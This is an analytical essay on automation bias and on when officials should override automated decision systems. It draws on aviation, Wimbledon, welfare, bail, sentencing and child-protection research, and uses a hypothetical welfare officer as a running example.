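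Pilots may disobey a TCAS advisory only if following it would "jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". The CAA's *SERA.3201 General* also leaves the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. Neither provision lets pilots override TCAS simply because they disagree with it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, warned in *SIB 2013-11R1* that crews might read some aircraft manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they could see. FlightGlobal explains that crews should follow the advisory because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft and a controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS does.

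Regulators require this obedience without claiming that TCAS is infallible. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) required pilots to follow advisories, but it also called the software then in use an "unacceptable safety risk" and ordered airlines to install a new version. Studies had put the remaining risk at about one mid-air collision in 37 million flight hours.

Even so, pilots often do not comply. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories using a year of European radar data. By the official guidance, pilots had responded correctly after eight seconds in only 38% of the cases that could be assessed, and in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction. Much of this apparent noncompliance was due to slowness rather than defiance. When the study allowed for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft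 can change course, 55% of responses were correct and only 1% were opposite, though 31% were too weak.

Compliance does seem to matter. In the closest encounters, aircraft that correctly followed an instruction to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 407 feet, compared with 60 feet for those that did the opposite. (There were only four aircraft in the one group and two in the other.)

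EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots, in which 15% of advisories were not followed. The main reason, given for 45% of these, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. Many of those pilots may have been right that there was no danger, but any exception a regulator wrote for them would also cover a pilot who had seen the wrong aircraft.

### A line call that never came

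In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system that uses more than 450 cameras across 18 courts (RNZ, 2025). On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed out. The system made no call. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play and phoned the officials who ran the system. He then announced that it had been "unable to track the last point" and ordered the players to replay it (TNT Sports, 2025). Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and the game, though she won the match.

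An operator had switched off part of the system by mistake, and it stayed off for a whole game, missing three calls. The umpire made the first two himself without realising that the system was off, according to a club statement quoted by EssentiallySports (2025). The system is normally silent when a ball is in, so nobody could tell that it was off until a ball landed far enough out for everyone to notice.

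Television replays showed that the ball was out, but the umpire could not use them because Wimbledon had scrapped its replay review procedure (Associated Press, 2025). Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had seen the ball out himself. It is unclear whether he could have acted on that. According to *Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova says she 'gets Jelena Ostapenko's point'* (2025), a Tennis.com report, that year's Grand Slam rulebook had no printed rule on when an umpire may overrule the system. The men's tour had added one to its own rules after the technology missed calls at two tournaments in 2024.

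The club said that the umpire had followed the established process and that it still had "full confidence in the accuracy of the ball-tracking technology". The technology may be accurate, but it doesn't help when it is off. Kartal thought that replaying the point was the fairest solution, but it was not, because people knew where the ball had landed.

### When strict obedience is defensible

The case for obeying TCAS rests on four conditions. Pilots in two aircraft may need to act on compatible instructions. They have no time to check, since only about 35 seconds passed between the advisories and the collision at Überlingen. Researchers measure how the system performs, and regulators replace it when it falls short. Its failures usually leave a trace in radar data or flight recorders. Pilots do not always need to coordinate, because only one aircraft received an advisory in 84% of the encounters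 that Michalski and Drozdowski studied, but they lack time to check in every encounter.

Tennis meets some of these conditions. Players need an immediate call to know whether to keep playing, and organisers can test the cameras against balls whose landing point they know. Wimbledon lacked a reliable way to detect that the system was off. An indicator on the umpire's screen would have helped more than a general power to overrule close calls, because a camera probably judges those better than an umpire does.

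Welfare agencies usually don't meet the first two conditions. Nobody else has to coordinate their actions with Sorley's payment, and Brandt has time to ring a town hall. An agency may reasonably want its officers to treat similar applicants alike, but it can correct inconsistent decisions on review, whereas nobody can reverse a collision between two aircraft. It could measure how often its system is right about residence, but it would have to look for mistakes, because an applicant who gives up leaves no record of the system's mistake.

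Police officers sometimes have only seconds to act, such as when they receive an alert that a driver is armed. That can justify treating the alert as true until they have secured the scene, but not ignoring a birth certificate once the person is in custody and there is time to read it. A face-matching app's accuracy may also have been measured on clearer photographs than officers can take on the street.

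Judges have days or weeks to consider a sentence. Consistency between courts matters more in sentencing than in most welfare cases, but a risk score can improve consistency even if it is only advisory. Its errors are particularly hard to measure. If judges imprison everyone the score labels likely to reoffend, nobody can find out, at least until those people are released, which of them would have stayed out of trouble. Judges who sometimes depart from the score produce some of the evidence needed to check it.

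If tests show that officials do worse than the system on some kind of case, even after weighing the harm from each kind of mistake, an agency can forbid overrides for those cases and allow them elsewhere. Brandt's agency, for example, could allow overrides only for applicants from the late-reporting towns.

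## How automation bias affects officials' choices

Even if Brandt's agency lets her override the register search, she has to notice when it is wrong, and automation bias makes that less likely. The psychologists who named the bias did much of their early work in the 1990s with students and pilots in flight simulators. An official processing applications faces a similar choice between acting on what the system shows and spending time checking it against something else.

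### How an output displaces other evidence

Before the agency had a system, Brandt read every certificate because she had no other way to learn how long an applicant had lived in the country. Now the screen shows her in a second, and her attention moves away from the certificate. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes one explanation, that people spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can and treat the automated cue as a shortcut. Doctors reading scans and heart tracings show the bias even when they have nothing else to do, although multitasking was once thought to be the main cause.

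If Brandt does open the file, she will already have fourteen months in mind. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*: people start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little. The certificate's thirty-one months now looks like a discrepancy, which a forgery would explain. Had she read the certificate first, she might have asked what was wrong with the register. Expectations can also change what people remember. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots in simulated flights tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had never appeared.

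Responsibility also begins to feel shared. Brandt may think the search has settled the question of residence, while its designers assumed that an officer would check the result. A reviewer may assume that both the search and Brandt have checked the dates, even though nobody may have compared them.

### Errors of omission and commission

An official makes an *error of omission* when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Brandt would make this error if she paid an applicant whose file contained two different identity numbers because no warning appeared. An official makes an *error of commission* when she follows a wrong output although other available evidence contradicts it. Brandt would make this error if she refused Sorley without reading his certificate and the certificate was right.

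Complacency is a failure to monitor a system. *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), a set of conference slides on public law, describes a complacent operator as one who "starts to assume that the system is infallible" and so stops watching it. An operator shows automation bias when she ignores contrary information, or does not look for it, in making a decision. The two overlap heavily, but an officer can be complacent for years without making a mistake if the system happens to be right. Her automation bias shows only when there is evidence against an output.

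Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both kinds of error in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the experiment should raise alarm about cockpit design. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press.

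Across 100 events, the automated aid failed to give a needed alert six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
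| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid still improved the students' overall performance, because it helped more on the events it got right than it hurt on the events where it failed. But the students added little of their own. The aid was right on 88 events in 100, and the students using it were right on about 89, although they had gauges that would have let them correct every one of its mistakes. On the 12 events where the aid failed, they responded correctly about six times, compared with about 12 for students who had no aid.

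Skitka's questionnaire supports the idea that people hand over responsibility. Students made more errors of both kinds if they said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map, or if they believed following it made them more accurate. These are correlations, so some students may have described their behaviour after the fact.

Trained people make the same mistakes. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. In a 2017 study, 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions on a simulated system. When the system's advice was wrong, they made 33.3% more errors of omission on simple cases than students without advice, and 65.8%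 more errors of commission.

### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues call it *weak automation bias* when an officer follows a wrong output because she never looked at the evidence against it, and *strong automation bias* when she considers that evidence and follows the output anyway. If Brandt leaves Sorley's certificate in its envelope, her bias is weak. If she reads it, thinks it is probably genuine and still refuses him because the search is usually right, her bias may be strong.

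To find out which of these had happened in the simulator, Skitka ran a further experiment in which she asked 70 students to imagine a computer that told them to shut down one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. She told them how reliable each source was, varying the two figures independently from 50% to 90%. The students showed no overall preference for the computer, and most followed whichever source was more reliable. In two similar experiments, 69 and 61 other students also showed no preference for the computer, although they leaned towards whichever source told them to do something.

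These results suggest that the students in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges. When somebody put both readings in front of them, the bias disappeared. An imaginary engine is a weak test of behaviour in a real emergency, but the finding is encouraging because an agency can more easily show officials a certificate next to a search result than change how they think.

Checking the evidence oneself does not always prevent automation bias. In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without advice from an AI system. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all estimates made with the AI. Time pressure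 made these mistakes larger but not more frequent.

In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people judged from a partner's past choices whether the partner would cooperate in a game. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated themselves when they had no advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

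#### Why the strong form may be a separate wrong

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a kind of negligence. An officer who does not open the envelope fails to take the care her role requires, and exposes Sorley to a harm she could easily have prevented. An officer with strong bias has taken some care, so the fault in her decision cannot be carelessness.

They argue that she fails in her duty to exercise judgement. Institutions keep a human in high-stakes decisions so that somebody will be willing to question the output and able to justify the result to the person affected. That justification has to rest on reasons specific to his case, such as where he was living two years ago. An officer who has seen a good reason to think the output wrong, and replies only that the search is usually right, has not given a reason of this kind. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this worse than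 the same error by a system that had openly been given the decision, presumably because the human's presence gives a false assurance that someone has judged the case.

They also think strong bias compromises the official's own autonomy. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges, knows that the patient smoked heavily, and concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the software classifies it as benign. This action contradicts the radiologist's own belief. They admit that the argument doesn't apply to someone who is unsure of her own assessment and trusts the system more, because she can follow the system without contradicting herself.

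The main objection is that an official who defers to the system may not be biased at all. Defenders of pre-emption would call her choice sensible if the system has the better record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust means trusting a system more than its performance warrants, regardless of how confident the user feels. In their example, a loan officer defers to a score that labels an applicant high-risk. He knows that the system's data contain too few people with irregular incomes like the applicant's, so his general experience of the system gives him no reason to trust it in this case.

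The reply works for the loan officer, because he knew about the gap in the data before he decided. It works less well for the pathologists, because calling their 38 harmful changes biased and their 29 helpful ones sensible judges the decisions by outcomes the pathologists could not see at the time. Their results do show that following the AI against their own judgement did slightly more harm than good overall, and a hospital that knew this would have reason to tell them. The moral complaint against Brandt is strongest if she refuses Sorley knowing that his town sends in its records late.

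Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible to an officer only if someone in that role could recognise its importance with reasonable effort. If Brandt has only ninety seconds for each file and cannot check it in that time, the fault lies mainly with whoever set the limit.

### Experiments with public decisions

Flight simulators test people under pressure and with divided attention. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in a setting closer to an office. In the first of three experiments in the Netherlands, published together in 2023, 605 people saw a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow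 it.

The 904 people in the second experiment also showed no automation bias. This experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background as well. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

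The null results show only that people did not prefer a machine's advice to an expert's. People may still have given too much weight to both. The results also fit Skitka's engine scenarios, because in each case the contrary evidence was in plain view. An officer with Sorley's certificate open on her desk is in roughly the same position. An officer who sees only a column of results has to look for the evidence, as the students with the joystick did.

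*'Just like I thought'* (2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive-policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference. This suggests that officers are more likely to resist errors that strike them as odd than errors that confirm a prejudice. If Brandt already suspects that people from Sorley's town forge documents, a wrong refusal will look right to her, and she will feel that she has used her own judgement.

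Some agencies make errors hard to suspect by not counting them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule-based program called Avola that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. The city did not track error rates in its impact assessment, where it described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers did not observe a wrongful refusal, but in workshops with city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners they worked out how one could occur. A government database could be out of date, and the caseworker could accept the result because the program is supposed simply to apply the law. A caseworker who is given no error rate and told that the program only applies the law has little reason to look for errors.

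### How a claim of perfection could produce both trust and rejection

People can also trust a system too little. In five experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to stake money on forecasts by either an algorithm or a human. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The psychologists called this *algorithm aversion*. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

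One proposed explanation is the *perfect automation schema*, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is broken. People expect a colleague to make occasional mistakes, so they learn little from any one of them, but if they expect a machine to make none, a single mistake looks like proof of a fault. In a 2002 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants began by expecting an automated aid to do far better than a human one. Stephanie Merritt and colleagues (2015) later developed a questionnaire to measure the schema and found that it had two weakly related parts, all-or-nothing thinking and high expectations. Only the first was linked to a greater loss of trust after an aid made errors.

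Skitka's experiments did not test a claim of 100% reliability. She told students in the simulator that the aid was fallible. She described only the gauges and map as always right, and many students then failed to consult them. Three of the 40 students with the aid nevertheless recalled that it was 100% reliable. Any conclusion about what happens when an institution declares a system infallible is therefore an inference from findings about weaker claims.

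Her engine scenarios suggest that a declaration could mislead even unbiased people. Students who could see both readings made the sensible choice to follow the source they believed was more reliable. By the same rule, an officer who believed Brandt's director would follow the search even with the certificate next to the result.

Declaring a system infallible can also lead officials to trust it too little. Suppose Brandt believes the director for a year and then learns that the search confused two people with the same name. One error would hardly surprise her if she had expected 500 in 50,000 applications, but because she expected none, she may conclude that the search is worthless and start overriding it whenever she disagrees. In the earlier example, officers who did that got 2,500 applications wrong. An agency that announces perfection could therefore get too little checking before the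 first visible error and too much overriding after it. Merritt's results suggest that the damage would come mainly from making the claim absolute, so telling staff that a system is very good should be safer than telling them that it cannot fail.

But admitting that a system is fallible does not solve the problem. The students in Skitka's simulator estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who thought that it failed more often did make fewer errors, but this could be because they had checked more and so had noticed more failures. Steady performance can also make people less attentive. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitoring an automated system caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. A system that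 works for months at a time may convince its users that it is infallible even if the director never says so.

### When accepting costs less than rejecting

The UK Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases staff should act on and how. In an account published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office says that a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation and that there are no targets for either.

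IPIC reportedly requires staff to give reasons when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The campaign group Privacy International complained to the regulator in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which reviews electronic tagging (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Computer Weekly reports the group's claim that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. A statement on behalf of affected people, which Privacy International published, says officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. These are allegations from one side of a dispute, and they do not show how often staff accept a wrong recommendation.

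A rule of this kind can change decisions even if nobody trusts the system too much. In the earlier example, detaining a citizen was a loss of 20 and releasing a non-citizen a loss of 5, so an officer who could not check would follow a flag if the chance that it was wrong was below 20%. Suppose that rejecting a flag also brings her a loss of 3, from paperwork and awkward questions. If she counts that loss, she will follow any flag with less than a 32% chance of being wrong. When the chance is between 20% and 32%, she will detain people she would otherwise have released, even though she knows how likely the flags are to be wrong.

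Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish institutional pressure to follow a system from automation bias. They cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. American doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, may attract attention as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences. Teaching these people about bias would achieve little, because they correctly understand the risks they face.

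Deferring to the system can lead to more deference. An official who seldom rejects its outputs gets little practice at finding errors and may stop trusting herself to find them. Her agency may take the low number of rejections as evidence that the system is accurate.

An agency might have a good reason to make staff justify rejections. If officers often replace correct outputs with wrong ones, a little extra work will discourage careless overrides, and the written reasons will help reviewers find real faults. But acceptances then leave no record of what the officer looked at. Requiring a short reason for both acceptances and rejections would remove the difference in effort but slow every decision. Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances would take less time. In Sorley's case, "no contrary evidence on file" would be false, and an officer who had to write it might notice the certificate.

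### Which remedies work

Several obvious remedies have done little in experiments. When Skitka ran her simulator again with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, working in pairs had no measurable effect on either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no measurable difference either, nor did telling students in training that they *must* check its instructions. An agency that relies on a second signature or a standing reminder should therefore find out whether it reduces errors.

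Teaching the students about automation bias itself helped somewhat. Those who learned what errors of omission and commission were, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission, where students had to notice that an instruction was missing, which is harder than doubting one on the screen.

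People seem to check an automated system more after experiencing its failures. In a small 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people controlled a simulated industrial process with the help of an automated aid. Those who had experienced some of the aid's failures during training later checked more of the information behind its advice, though still less than they should have. Algorithm aversion also suggests a danger in showing staff only mistakes. Brandt's agency could therefore show her ten wrong results from the late-reporting towns and tell her how many correct ones the search had produced over the same period.

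Asking people to form their own view first deals with anchoring more directly. In a study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs that made participants think before relying on an AI's advice, including one in which they decided before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least. Judging first also does not guarantee independence, since the players in Klingbeil's game had judged their partner before the advice arrived and many still followed it. But it does at least create a record. If Brandt enters the date on the certificate before the search result appears, the agency can see every disagreement and every time she deferred to the system.

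Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Holding them accountable only for how well they tracked a moving target with a joystick did not help. Many agencies measure how quickly officers clear their files, which resembles accountability for the tracking task. But Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but a careful pilot might well do all three without one causing another.

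Explanations are the least dependable of the popular remedies. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2023 research in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to do so. In Dzindolet's 2002 study, people trusted an aid more after hearing why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Current AI models can display what looks like step-by-step reasoning. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue that this makes a model seem like a mind worth deferring to, even though the displayed steps may not match how it reached its answer. They report no experiment and do not claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. Their argument gives an agency a reason to prefer a list of the records a system used, which an officer can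 check, over a fluent account of why the answer is right.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two further tools but have not tested either on officials like Brandt. A *reflection machine* prompts users to think critically about an output, and a *defeater* warns them that a particular output may be unreliable. The failure of Skitka's "Verify" label is a reason to doubt any prompt that appears every time, since people soon learn to ignore it. A defeater would appear only when there was something to check. On Sorley's file, it might read, "This town's records often arrive more than a year late."

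## Whether officials' overrides make decisions better

An official who resists automation bias will notice more of a system's errors, but she may also override more of its correct outputs. Researchers have tried to measure which effect is larger in child protection, bail, sentencing and hiring. In a study of bail judges, about nine in ten made worse decisions by overriding an algorithm, and the rest made better ones.

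### Real and imagined broken legs

In the 1950s, Paul Meehl described a formula for predicting whether a professor would go to the cinema that night. The formula uses facts such as his age and how outgoing he is, and gives a probability of 90%. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because its designers left out broken legs, which are too rare to appear in their data.

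Meehl nevertheless defended formulas. A doctor can confirm a broken leg with an X-ray, and a broken leg almost always keeps a person at home. Psychologists who overruled a formula usually had much weaker evidence, such as an impression from an interview. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones.

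Overriding the system because of a weak clue can make decisions worse even if the clue is real. Tired people may stay at home more often than others, but if most of them still go out, an observer who overrides every prediction that a tired person will go out will spoil more predictions than she corrects. The officer who released every flagged person who spoke the language fluently made the same mistake.

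*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with the example of parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Researchers have since had many more overrides to study, by officials in Pennsylvania and elsewhere.

### Call workers and a miscalculated score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using public records on the family. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", but a worker can still decide against it if a supervisor approves.

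The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of the scores, partly because database searches were wrongly returning zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown, in a dataset of 11,802 reports. Workers overrode the tool by not sending 34% of the reports labelled mandatory for investigation, and 43% of those given that label by mistake.

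The officials were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Later visits suggest that they chose well, because after investigating, the county accepted more than half of the families with understated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

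The recalculated score is still only a prediction, so the study shows that workers often compensated for a faulty calculation, not that they could have improved on a working tool. They didn't need to know that anything was broken, because they had heard the call and could open the same records that the tool was misreading. They could therefore see a family's history even when the tool had counted it as zero.

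Officials may also catch errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland, where human error had made some sentencing recommendations too high or too low. The judges tended to discount the ones that were too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

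The natural test of these overrides is whether defendants later missed court or were arrested again, which the study calls misconduct. But people in jail can do neither, so nobody finds out whether a judge was right to detain them. Because of this gap, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero to 98% without further assumptions.

A judge may also override the algorithm without disagreeing with it about anyone's risk. Suppose the algorithm would release the 80 safest of 100 defendants, and the judge follows the algorithm's ranking but releases the 90 safest. She overrides it ten times only because she is more lenient.

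Angelova and colleagues could avoid both problems because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases indicate how defendants below that score behave when free. From these cases, the economists estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did, but had chosen which ones.

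By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% of the judges (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than if they had picked people at random. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%.

The study's averages show how trained judges could do worse than chance. Of every 100 defendants, 83 were released, and about 13 of those missed court or were arrested. If all 100 had been released, the estimated total would have been about 15. The 17 people in jail would therefore have added fewer than two cases, a rate of roughly 9%, compared with 16% among those released. The 9% is rough because it depends on an extrapolation, but it suggests that the judges often detained the safer people.

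These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, without speaking to the defendant. An official who can question the person and telephone a town hall might do better. Algorithms also do not always make better decisions than judges. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that an algorithm's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate.

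### Officials with other aims

The law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it was fair to evaluate their decisions on that basis. The results barely changed when the economists gave more weight to more harmful kinds of misconduct, which some judges might have cared about most. Sentencing decisions are harder to evaluate because a judge may properly consider blame as well as risk.

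In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced sentences. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion (a sentence without jail or prison) were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who scored just above the cutoff. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for it. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

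Part of the explanation is age. Young people reoffend more often, so they have higher risk scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older ones, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record much of this leniency as error, but a judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less punishment would say that discretion exists for this purpose. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac describe a trade-off in which strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.

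Some of the judges' departures from the scores served no defensible purpose. Racial disparities grew in the courts that relied most on the scores, partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

Brandt's decisions are more like bail decisions than sentencing decisions. The heating allowance depends on two years' residence, so her agency can fairly judge her overrides by whether she gets the dates right. If the law also let her waive the rule for hardship, some of her overrides would look like mistakes to anyone who checked only the dates.

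### What an override rate can show

An agency might hope to identify careless officers by counting how often each one overrides the system. That would have worked fairly well for the company hiring managers studied in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), though they were not officials and had no public duties towards applicants. The study covered 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and 445 managers could hire whomever they liked. A manager made an exception by hiring someone with a lower grade while someone with a higher grade went unhired.

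Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed in the job 6–7% less time. Staying mattered to these firms because half their workers left within 99 days, and training took up several weeks of that. Green applicants whom managers passed over and hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, which suggests that the managers had not spotted something the test missed. However, Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned a manager down, hiring a yellow one would wrongly count as an exception.

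The better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An agency that promoted the judges with the fewest overrides would therefore have done little better than choosing at random.

How often officials override also depends on how much a mistake could harm them personally. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with the idea that judges risk less blame for releasing someone when the algorithm recommended it. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even where the predictions had not changed. By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations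 When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee each decision. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies, including some about the Allegheny tool. He argues that they require oversight that most research suggests people cannot provide reliably. He also argues that, by offering a safeguard that does not work, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers pass the blame to front-line staff. If Brandt's agency wrongly refuses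 Sorley, it can point out that an officer approved the refusal.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to a misleading environmental label. It cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. A combination can fail this comparison and still beat an official working alone. But the pattern suggests that an overseer who improved decisions with a poor system may make them worse once the system improves.

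Green would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight. He proposes that an agency first publish a written justification for using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. Under his proposal, it should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, whoever oversees it.

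Brandt's agency could get some of this evidence cheaply by giving officers 1,000 old refusals whose dates it has since confirmed, then counting how many wrong refusals the officers catch and how many correct ones they reverse. It needs these two figures to calculate whether an override is worth having.

The critique is strongest against policies that assume, without checking, that oversight works. It has exceptions as a claim about what people can do, namely the Allegheny call workers and the best tenth of the bail judges. It is also unclear what should happen when oversight fails its test. Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision. Angelova and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, estimating that letting the algorithm decide would prevent about 300 instances of misconduct a year in the city they studied without detaining more people. Green objects to full automation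 because fixed rules cannot adapt to circumstances their designers did not foresee, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

### What overrides are worth besides accuracy

Defenders of overrides can reply that their benefits go beyond average accuracy, because they can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. In Allegheny County, workers kept investigating families with surprisingly low scores, and a manager who asked why might have traced the pattern to the false zeros. This benefit depends on someone asking, however, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report that the overrides led the county to the fault.

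An override can also serve the person affected. Sorley can reasonably expect somebody to read his certificate and have the power to act on it, however well the search does on average.

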